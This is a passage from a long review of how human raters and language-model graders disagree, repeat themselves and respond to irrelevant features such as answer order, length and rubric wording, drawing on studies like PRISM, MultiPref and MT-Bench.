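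Raters who understand the prompt can also interpret the instructions differently. A MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Raters will choose the long answer if they take "helpful" to mean thorough, and the short one if they take it to mean quick to use. In this case the rubric needs to be clearer, for example by specifying that a simple question deserves a short answer unless the user asks for more.

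None of these fixes removes disagreement that comes from differences in values. Another user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer listed some, and the other was that physical discipline is not acceptable. Two people can agree on what the user wanted and what the rubric means, and still disagree about whether the rubric is right. If 60% of people favour one answer, a majority of a three-person panel will choose it 65% of the time, and a majority of a 101-person panel will choose it 98% of the time. The larger panel's verdict is more predictable, but 40% of people still disagree with it. Reporting the split is sensible, even if the developer then has to pick a policy.

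A vote count doesn't show which of these causes led to a disagreement. Asking raters for their reasons helps, and so does letting them confer. OpenAI's researchers reached near-unanimity after discussing their summary comparisons, which suggests that most of their disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked something. Some may have deferred to a colleague, though.

### How ratings change with who is asked

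Differences in values would matter less if any reasonably large group of raters gave the same overall result. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. They wrote their own prompts, and the researchers asked them to discuss their values or a controversial subject in some conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

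In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating them 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, with ratings that varied widely around an average of 54.

Different groups of participants ranked the models differently. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and badly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of this variation may be chance, since random samples of 100 participants also gave noisy rankings, and some may arise because people in different places ask about different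 things. But people disagreed even when they had asked practically the same question, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. The US population got a worse result when 100 American men chose than when a representative sample of 100 Americans did. When 100 white Americans chose, the average result for the population seemed to improve, but non-white participants were worse off, so a good average can hide a loss to a minority. Even the most popular model, when it appeared alongside three others, was a US participant's top choice only 45% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but still less than half.

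PRISM probably understates the range of opinion because its participants were all English-speaking online crowdworkers and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

### When several answers are acceptable

Raters comparing two answers must always pick a winner, even if they would be happy with both. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" for Malaysia, which Malaya formed that year with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A reward model that learns only the more popular date will score the other lower.

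In one study, 20 Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts on local issues. Three people saw each prompt, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three people. Choosing a single winner would therefore leave out many answers that most people accepted. For example, the answer in the third position came top on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three people accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate practice. Two of them also accepted an answer that explained the tension between national identity and business communication, but a single-winner rule would discard it.

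Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, so the study shows that people often find several answers acceptable. But if they had accepted answers at that rate at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The 79% figure is therefore no evidence that the answers appealed to distinct cultural perspectives. For evidence of distinct perspectives, the researchers rely on the reasons participants wrote down.

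Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how to test a model grader when a single rater would consider more than one verdict reasonable, which they call "rating indeterminacy". Suppose raters must say whether a comment is toxic, yes or no. Everyone finds comment A harmless and answers no. Everyone sees a case for either verdict on comment B, gives it the benefit of the doubt, and also answers no. The recorded answers are identical, yet a moderator who wants to remove anything arguably toxic would remove only B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can't recover this difference from forced choices unless the task tells raters how to resolve doubtful cases.

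The researchers instead let raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable, and have the grader do the same. For each verdict, they compare the share of people who would include it with the share of repeated runs in which the grader does, then average the squared differences. This distinguishes a grader that accepts different verdicts on a comment than people do from one that accepts the same verdicts but chooses differently when it must pick one. Models vary a lot in how they make that choice. On a task about the fluency of summaries, graders that had answered "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

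Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a grader chosen by its forced-choice agreement could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen by their method. On toxicity, the grader that best matched people's decisions, Mistral Small, ranked second from last on the usual test. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people saw a second reasonable verdict. They tried a range of rates, and the losses grew as the assumed rate rose.

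The fixes take fairly little work. A developer can add a "maybe" or "tie" option and define when to use it. If a forced-choice dataset already exists, collecting ratings both with and without that option on about 100 items recovers most of the benefit. If that isn't possible, comparing the grader with the whole distribution of votes is better than comparing it with the majority label.

### What model graders do with a split

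Zhang and colleagues found that reward models give two answers clearly different scores even when people disagree about which is better, though a grader could instead call a tie or score them similarly. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5, after reducing the raters' scores to a single majority label. The gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most raters called a tie. The gap was 1.22 on split pairs and 1.34 on sharply split pairs, both closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for ties.

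A prompted model grader behaved similarly on MultiPref. It picked a winner in 73% of pairs where people agreed on a winner, 43% of pairs that most people called a tie, and 76% of pairs where people sharply disagreed.

Its preferences were also consistent. When one answer complied with a contentious request and the other refused, it chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, it favoured those that suggested a solution or professional help over those that only said the model couldn't comply. A developer whose policy is to refuse whenever some users would object will lose marks for following it. Zhang and colleagues also examined 50 prompts likely to divide people from WildBench, a benchmark of real users' prompts. In the 21 cases where one model complied and another refused, the grader preferred the compliant answer every time. In six other cases, one model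 asked the user to clarify a vague request, and the grader preferred the other model's answer in five of them.

They propose removing such prompts from general benchmarks. That would score models more fairly, but refusal decisions are among the behaviours a developer most needs to check. It may be better to test these decisions separately, with the developer's policy as the rubric.

Model graders can learn to predict disagreement between people to some extent. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores that different people might give, instead of a single score. Given a sharply split MultiPref pair and another pair, these models rated the split one as more divisive about 62% of the time, which is still a weak signal. Ordinary reward models did so 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The new models were no less accurate at picking the preferred answer.

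An explicit option to express doubt may also help. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models and three annotators contested questions with a "hard to say" option. Models tended to choose that option on the same aspects of a case as the annotators did. When a model and an annotator disagreed, the model had usually chosen "hard to say" while the annotator had taken a side.

Model graders can appear to outperform people on divisive items, but *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this apparent advantage can result from how the items were selected. He and colleagues reanalysed three benchmarks of software tasks, including one in which six people rated how well programmers had described changes to their code. On nearly half of those descriptions, the ratings were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. If researchers select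 items because certain raters disagreed on them, those raters will necessarily show poor agreement on those items, while a grader whose ratings were not used in the selection is not affected in this way. On a benchmark of code summaries, He and colleagues replaced the grader with a person whose ratings had not been used to select the items, and that person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. The best graders from the original studies scored below a fairly matched human baseline on all three benchmarks, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

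### Whose judgements graders reproduce

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 annotators of known gender, age, race and education. The annotators had rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness, so the results may not carry over to chatbot answers. For each text, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings from each demographic group.

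When the prompt included no demographic information, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators, and about equally close to those of men and women. Among models trained to follow instructions, which people normally use as graders, the average gap between how closely they matched white and Black annotators was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point. This gap was modest but ran in the same direction for most of the models.

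Occhipinti and colleagues found that asking models to answer as a member of a particular group moved their answers closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness. It can also understate disagreement within a group. Of four women who rated one comment about laws on women's bodies, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Asked to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all".

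*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar slight skew in judgements of what is reasonable, a standard that courts often apply. The people who supply reference labels can also skew them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' North American background may have influenced their verdicts.

Model graders can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model graders scored the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning about European human rights cases. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among three human annotators. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The annotators agreed so little that their average is an unreliable benchmark, but the models' consistency clearly didn't come from matching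 it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that on contested subjects such as hate speech, this kind of uniformity can hide important differences.

People and model graders disagree partly because they weigh qualities differently. In *DSArena* (2026), a comparison of data analysis agents, three recent models matched human votes 66% to 67% of the time. The models put more weight than people did on statistical justification and less on clear visuals.

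*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) examined these weights directly. In the study, 21 model graders compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and detail. Even when two graders chose different winners, they agreed about 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. In one case, 19 graders split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful. Seven people who judged 21 pairs chosen for disagreement also agreed more often on individual qualities (93% of the time) than on the winner (58%).

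So graders often disagree less about what the responses contain than about which qualities matter most. Factual accuracy is an exception, because when graders chose different winners, they agreed on it only 64% of the time. A dispute over the Berlin Wall pair could therefore be about how much the error matters or about whether there is an error.

### Who chooses the rubric

A fixed rubric can make verdicts more uniform, but those verdicts can depend heavily on how someone words it. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had models grade an online shop's chatbot for toxicity. With a short rubric, one model's agreement with people was −0.398, worse than chance. With the longer guideline that the human annotators had used, it was 0.757. Another model apparently read part of the scale backwards under the short rubric.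 The longer guideline helped every model on toxicity, but only some on bias and personalization.

A rubric also leaves some choices to the grader, such as how much warmth makes up for a wrong date when the instruction is only "Consider accuracy and warmth." Cao and colleagues used each grader's past choices to estimate how it weighted different criteria, and found that one of Google's Gemma models gave empathy more weight than correctness. The subjectivity that a rubric removes from individual verdicts therefore remains in its author's decisions and in whatever the grader learned during training.

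Defenders of model grading can reply that people can at least inspect a written rubric. Anyone who thinks it undervalues accuracy can rewrite the relevant line and rerun the evaluation to see which verdicts change. This is much harder with forty contractors who haven't written down what they mean by "helpful". The weight a model grader gives each quality can also be examined to some extent. Cao and colleagues kept each grader's judgements of individual qualities and refitted the weights to match a chosen set of reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66% to 72%.

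This reply is good, but it depends on how a developer sets the standard. Janusko and colleagues also improved their graders by training a short string of numbers that is placed before the rubric in the model's input. These numbers brought verdicts closer to the average human rating, but nobody can read or dispute them. Even with readable weights, someone must decide whose labels the weights should fit. The preferred answers tended to be wordier in one of the datasets that Cao and colleagues used, and less wordy in another.

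## Whether a grader repeats its own verdict

Two people may score an answer differently because they want different things from a chatbot, but that explanation works less well when one person gives the same answer two different scores. A grader that changes its verdicts for no reason also can't agree reliably with anyone else. Test-retest studies check for such changes by giving a grader the same item again, sometimes after altering a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers.

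### People scoring the same thing twice

There is little test-retest data on people. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks for generated text include none. Ghafouri and colleagues instead searched the PRISM conversations for accidental repeats and found 683 near-duplicate pairs that the same person had scored. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

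The 20% figure probably overstates how often people changed their minds. The two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, and only 44 of those pairs also came from the same model. In the 71 pairs where the text differed, the participant may have had a good reason to give different scores. An appendix reports a much higher rate with the same cutoffs, 55% of 43,933 pairs, but many of those pairs may be different models' answers to the same opening message, which people ought to score differently.

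Context may also explain some of the exact repeats. A grader can find a plain greeting dull when it appears next to a friendlier one, even if the same greeting looked fine among three worse ones.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. It contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. A person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 35.7% of cases, but for four of the seven pairs the ratings ought to differ. In one of these pairs, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps.

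The other three pairs make the same request in different words and are a better test. On these, 70.8% of people's ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
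| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the security question, many people changed their rating a lot, but in both directions, so the averages barely moved. On the reactor question, people rated the first wording about 15 points more harmful on average. That version mentions "ignoring alarms", which may sound more reckless than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Raters may also have seen a real difference, since a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

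### Having no opinion, and forming one on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues explain these results with two ideas from survey research. A non-attitude is an answer that someone without an opinion gives because they were asked. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it can change when something else comes to mind. For example, people react differently to a 90% survival rate than to the equivalent 10% mortality rate.

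The distinction affects how to handle inconsistent ratings. The researchers recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, because they contain no information about what anyone wants. Constructed preferences do contain some information. A person who picks answer A over answer B three times in four has a weak preference for A, and it can be reasonable to train on that.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 exact repeats in PRISM as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four more looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. In one case of constructed preference, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

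These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in general, because the researchers chose all 44 cases for having ratings at least 15 points apart. The classification also depended heavily on the topic. The researchers assumed that nobody has real preferences about greetings and thanks, so it is unsurprising that all 18 inconsistent ratings of such exchanges were classified as non-attitudes.

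A simpler explanation is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording of prompts. This is some evidence against pure carelessness, but someone who passes an attention check can still move a slider carelessly when rating "Hello".

The researchers argue that people's inconsistent ratings contain errors that are not symmetrical, so neither averaging nor better statistical models of noise can be expected to correct for them. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as about 13 points more harmful than the other half did.

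However, their finding that leaving out the least consistent raters reversed 18.6% of harm verdicts depends on an unusual definition of consistency. For each theme, such as privacy, the researchers compared how widely a person's scores varied across different prompts with how widely they varied across a random selection of prompts that the person had rated. Someone who finds some privacy questions innocent and others dangerous will therefore look inconsistent, even if they would repeat every score exactly. The reversals show that verdicts depend on which raters remain in the pool, but not that the excluded raters were unreliable. In simulations with panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

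Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know how widespread these problems are in RLHF data, or whether filtering raters would produce better reward models.

People were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). Annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. However, one point is a quarter of that scale, so a one-point shift would count as inconsistent under Ghafouri and colleagues' 15-point rule. Although the annotators were fairly consistent individually, they had different standards and agreed poorly with each other about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33.

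### Repetition and order in 21 model graders

Repeating a test is much easier with models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 model graders in March and April 2026, using three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons labelled by human preference), JudgeBench (350 pairs labelled for correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer).

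The researchers ran three tests. To measure agreement, they compared one verdict from each of the 21 graders on each item with the benchmark's label. To measure repetition, they had 17 graders judge each MT-Bench and JudgeBench item three to five times in each order. To measure bias, they had all 21 graders judge the MT-Bench pairs in both orders and checked whether position or length affected the result. They set every model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0.

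Norman and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently a grader repeated its own verdict. They measured position bias as how far the share of wins for the answer placed first was from 0.5, and also reported how often a verdict flipped when the order changed.

| Grader | Repetition, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
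| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts more reliably than any other grader but also had the largest position bias. The two are compatible because a grader that always chose the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable but had almost no preference for either position, so a developer who checked only repetition would have picked the wrong grader.

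When the order changed, Minimax M2.7 flipped its verdict about as often as Qwen, but its flips went in both directions, so its position bias was only 0.020. It also flipped more often than Qwen when the order stayed the same. Its flips therefore look mostly random, not mostly systematic like Qwen's.

The exact size of these biases is uncertain. If Qwen called no ties and all of its flips favoured one position, an 18.9% flip rate would give a position bias of about 0.095 under the stated definition, which is half the reported figure. Ties might explain the difference, or the published number might be the gap between the two positions' shares of wins. The contrast between Qwen and Claude is large enough to hold under either explanation.

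Verdicts were generally less stable on JudgeBench's harder items, where the median flip rate was 17%, compared with 9% on MT-Bench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder items.

Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to keep the graders comparable and stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdicts. This makes one of their conclusions hard to interpret. They had predicted that three reasoning models would have position biases below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. It had a small reasoning allowance, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had none. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a small allowance and a bias of 0.002, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had no allowance and a bias of 0.125. Other differences between the models may also have affected their biases, but the results can't show how reasoning models grade without these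 limits.

Norman and colleagues tested for length bias by correlating the difference in length with the verdict, and found values below 0.011 for every grader. They conclude that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023, but warn that other rubrics and tasks might give different results.

These values are suspiciously small. If the test covered all of MT-Bench in both orders, it produced nearly 4,800 verdicts per grader, and chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.01 in either direction. Most of the reported values are less than half that, possibly because the two orders cancelled each other out. Swapping a pair reverses both the length difference and the position of the winner. If the calculation reversed only one of these, a consistent preference for long answers would count once in each direction and disappear. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026)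 reports a length bias in all five of the 2026 language models it tested as graders, so it is too early to consider the problem solved.

### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues' graders matched the human verdict on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement and warn that a grader with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

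Chance is a small part of the explanation. With three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), they put chance agreement at about one third. The kappa for 85% agreement would then be:

(0.85 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.775

A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to raw agreement of about 65%, so correcting for chance accounts for about 17 points of the 37-point gap. Most of the gap seems to come from ties, because the 85% leaves out comparisons people labelled as ties, while kappa apparently includes them. GPT-4's agreement with people in Zheng and colleagues' study fell by about as much once ties were counted.

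RewardBench provides a check on chance correction because each pair has a preferred answer, with no ties. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94.0% of RewardBench's labels and had a kappa of 0.879. With a chance rate of one half, 94.0% agreement should give a kappa of 0.880, so the correction works as expected there and lowers the score by only 6 points.

Norman and colleagues rightly advise reporting kappa, but both figures should cover the same comparisons. Otherwise a reader may attribute to chance what is really difficulty with close comparisons.

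A kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench isn't necessarily poor, since Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha of 0.478 among the people who labelled a subset of the benchmark. If people agree only that well, a better grader can't score much higher than the others. This probably helps explain why the kappas of all 21 graders fall in a narrow range on MT-Bench but run from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

The narrow range of kappas on MT-Bench can hide large differences between graders. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 there, which suggests almost no progress over two years, but their kappas on JudgeBench are 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues point out that the benchmarks also measure different things, since MT-Bench tests whether a grader matches people's preferences and JudgeBench tests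 whether it recognises correct answers. They recommend testing a grader on at least one benchmark of each kind.

### Position bias on other tasks

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* concludes that position bias "has almost disappeared" from the 2026 language models it tested. Claude Opus 4.6's result on MT-Bench fits that conclusion, but studies of other tasks are less encouraging.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four graders compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped, depending on the grader. GPT-OSS-120b was the steadiest at 24%, but it had flipped on only 5% of comparisons in Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench test.

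Claude Haiku 4.5 also did much worse on summaries. In *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 cases. It chose the second summary shown in both orders in 794 of these cases, and the first in both orders in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent cases, and they were much less skewed toward one position.

*Tampered ML* (2026) asked graders to tell a research design from a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models with the most visible position bias on this task, despite a position bias score of 0.004 on MT-Bench. Position bias measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to position bias on another.

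Part of this is probably because some choices are close. Two summaries of one article can be almost equally good, and a grader that can't call a tie has to pick one. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) offers some support for this. Four graders' first verdicts on JudgeBench pairs were correct 60% to 69% of the time when the verdict stayed the same after a swap, but only 47% to 51% of the time, about chance, when it flipped. Zheng and colleagues' rule of counting a flip as a tie therefore seems sensible.

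A flip doesn't always mean that the grader was guessing. *Tampered ML* examined cases where a grader chose the sound design in one order but not the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in these cases, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, according to another model that checked the explanations. It could find the flaw, but whether it chose accordingly depended on the order. Counting such a case as a tie removes the position bias but also discards a correct verdict that the grader had good reasons for.

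### Running it again, rewording it, changing the scale

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same input, because language models normally choose each word partly at random. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models three times each on MT-Bench. The models' alphas across runs were 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times on only 61% of comparisons.

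*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a lower average flip rate of 13.6% between identical runs, but the rate was above 20% on 28% of questions. A grader with an acceptable average flip rate can therefore still be unreliable on many questions.

Norman and colleagues' alphas were much higher, from 0.89 to 0.99 on MT-Bench. They tested different, mostly newer models and set the temperature to 0, which removed most of the randomness.

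Haldar and Hockenmaier tested whether a grader repeats its own verdict on SummaC, a benchmark in which the grader decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. The table gives the average of the grader's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Grader | One run, on average | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
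| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off randomness (temperature 0) made verdicts repeatable but not more accurate. The researchers go further and conclude that it hurts performance, but the losses are under one percentage point and no larger than the normal variation between runs. Taking a majority of three runs did improve accuracy for all three models. A developer who needs reproducible results can use temperature 0, but shouldn't treat the stability as a sign of quality.

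The wording of the instructions can matter more than randomness, as Janusko and colleagues found when they gave their toxicity graders a full guideline instead of a short rubric. More detailed instructions do not always help, however. Haldar and Hockenmaier added worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but neither made their graders more reliable. Norman and colleagues used one template for all comparisons, so a different template might produce a different ranking of graders.

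In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, changing only the scale and allowing fractions. If the scale made no difference, a model that gave an item 4 out of 5 would also give it 8 out of 10 and 80 out of 100. The researchers converted the scores to a common range and measured how closely each model's scores matched across scales, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

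The average was about 0.95 on tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On MT-Bench it was 0.74, and individual models ranged from 0.48 for Mistral 7B to about 0.87 for the best. The models ran at temperature 1, so some of the difference between scales is probably ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the runs on the same scale would have shown how much.

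Li and colleagues also compared the models' average scores with those of 12 graduate students. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, and lowest on the 0–10 scale, at 0.805. The difference is modest, and on the MT-Bench items alone the order was reversed, with the highest agreement on the 0–10 scale. A scale that worked well in one study is therefore not a safe default for another, and scores from studies with different scales may not be comparable.

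### What averaging can fix

Averaging several verdicts helps with some of these inconsistencies and not with others. Suppose a grader's score is the correct score plus a fixed bias b and random noise with a standard deviation of σ. If the noise is independent between runs, the average of n runs has an expected squared error of:

b² + σ²/n

Averaging more runs reduces the random scatter in a grader's scores but not its consistent bias. If a grader scores 9 points too high on average and its scores scatter by 12 points between runs, the typical error of one run is 15 points. Averaging nine runs reduces the error to about 10 points, and averaging a thousand reduces it to about 9.

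In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), averaging repeated scores could remove almost none of the graders' error. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each scored 300 answers three times. Llama gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers and Qwen on 92.3%, so there was almost no noise to remove. Yet their scores correlated weakly with the average of nine people's ratings, at 0.275 and 0.340, and Llama's were 23 points too high on average. Both are weak graders by current standards, and a very small model wrote the answers they scored, but averaging can't remove consistent error from stronger graders either.

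A bias that adds the same amount to every score doesn't affect a comparison between two models, but a bias towards one kind of answer can distort it. If a grader is biased towards warm replies, it will choose the warm answer about the Berlin Wall however many times it runs.

Position bias is easier to deal with, because the researcher knows that the order causes it and can reverse that order. Running Qwen 3 8B fifty times in one order would give fifty nearly identical verdicts with the same bias. Running it once in each order exposes the bias, and combining the two verdicts largely cancels it. Minimax M2.7 would benefit more from repeated runs, since its flips were mostly random. Norman and colleagues recommend using at least three runs and both orders, and checking for position bias especially when a grader repeats its verdicts almost perfectly.

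The same reasoning applies to people. In PluriHarms, the average rating from about 90 people was nearly the same for both wordings of the security question, even though many of them contradicted themselves. Averaging did not remove the 15-point gap between the two reactor prompts, because the wording pushed people's ratings in the same direction. If the two prompts are equivalent, a larger panel would give a more precise estimate of that framing effect but would not remove it.

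### Are people or models steadier?

The 20% inconsistency rate in PRISM and the 13.6% flip rate in *The Coin Flip Judge?* do not show that models are more consistent than people, because the two rates measure different things. The PRISM figure counts differences of at least 15 points on a slider, often between two different answers, while the other counts changes of winner when a model receives identical input. People may also remember their earlier verdict, get tired or change their standards as they see more answers, none of which happens to a model that starts each run afresh.

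Li and colleagues' experiment allows a more direct comparison because people and models scored the same 150 items on the same scales. On the MT-Bench items, scored on the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the average score was 0.90 for the 12 people and 0.63 for the six models. Larger panels have an advantage on this measure, but the people were still more consistent with each other than the models were after adjusting to a single grader (about 0.43 versus 0.22). On more objective tasks, the two groups were about equally consistent.

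That comparison covers only 25 MT-Bench items, and 12 graduate students may have more in common than six models from different companies. It also measures agreement between members of a group, not whether each member repeats its own scores. Every student scored every item on all three scales, so the data could show how consistent each student's own scores are, but the main results report this only for models.

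Checking whether human raters repeat their own verdicts wouldn't be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5% to 8% of each rater's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that a project paying $5,000 for 10,000 ratings could add 500 repeats for $250. Giving the same repeats to a model grader, in the same format, would allow a fair comparison of human and model consistency.

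## Which irrelevant features sway people and models

A grader can give the same verdict every time and still be responding to something unrelated to quality, such as an answer's length or confident tone. Researchers test for this by changing one irrelevant feature of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. With the Berlin Wall pair, they might bold the date in the curt answer, or begin that answer with "According to historians at Oxford", and count how many graders switch to it.

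### Making sure that only one thing changed

Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. An edit that adds length may also add information, and one that removes hedging may remove a warning the user needed. The safest edits leave the answer's words alone and add a note beside it, such as a claim that most people preferred it. Rewrites need checking, so *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had six graduate students compare wordier and more emotional rewrites with the originals to see whether the rewriting had made the answers worse. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) controls for length when it tests other features.

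The model that rewrites the responses can also add its own style to them. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Command R wrote the longer versions and was also one of the graders, so any preference it showed for them could reflect either their length or its own style.

Questions with known answers avoid some of these problems. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds fabricated citations, an assertive tone or professional formatting to wrong answers and leaves the correct answers plain or hesitant. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests length by repeating sentences already in the answer, which makes the answer longer and strictly worse. These tests deliberately set style against quality, so they show that a grader can be misled, but not how often this happens with ordinary answers.

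### People and models on the same flawed answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) gave people and models the same altered answers to judge. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and corrected the results by hand. GPT-4, Claude 1 and 377 crowdworkers then compared the answers in both orders, for 5,280 comparisons in all. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree, judged a sample of 200.

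Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. The table shows the expected score of the correct answer of about 100 words against each altered version, calculated from these ratings. A tie counts as half a win.

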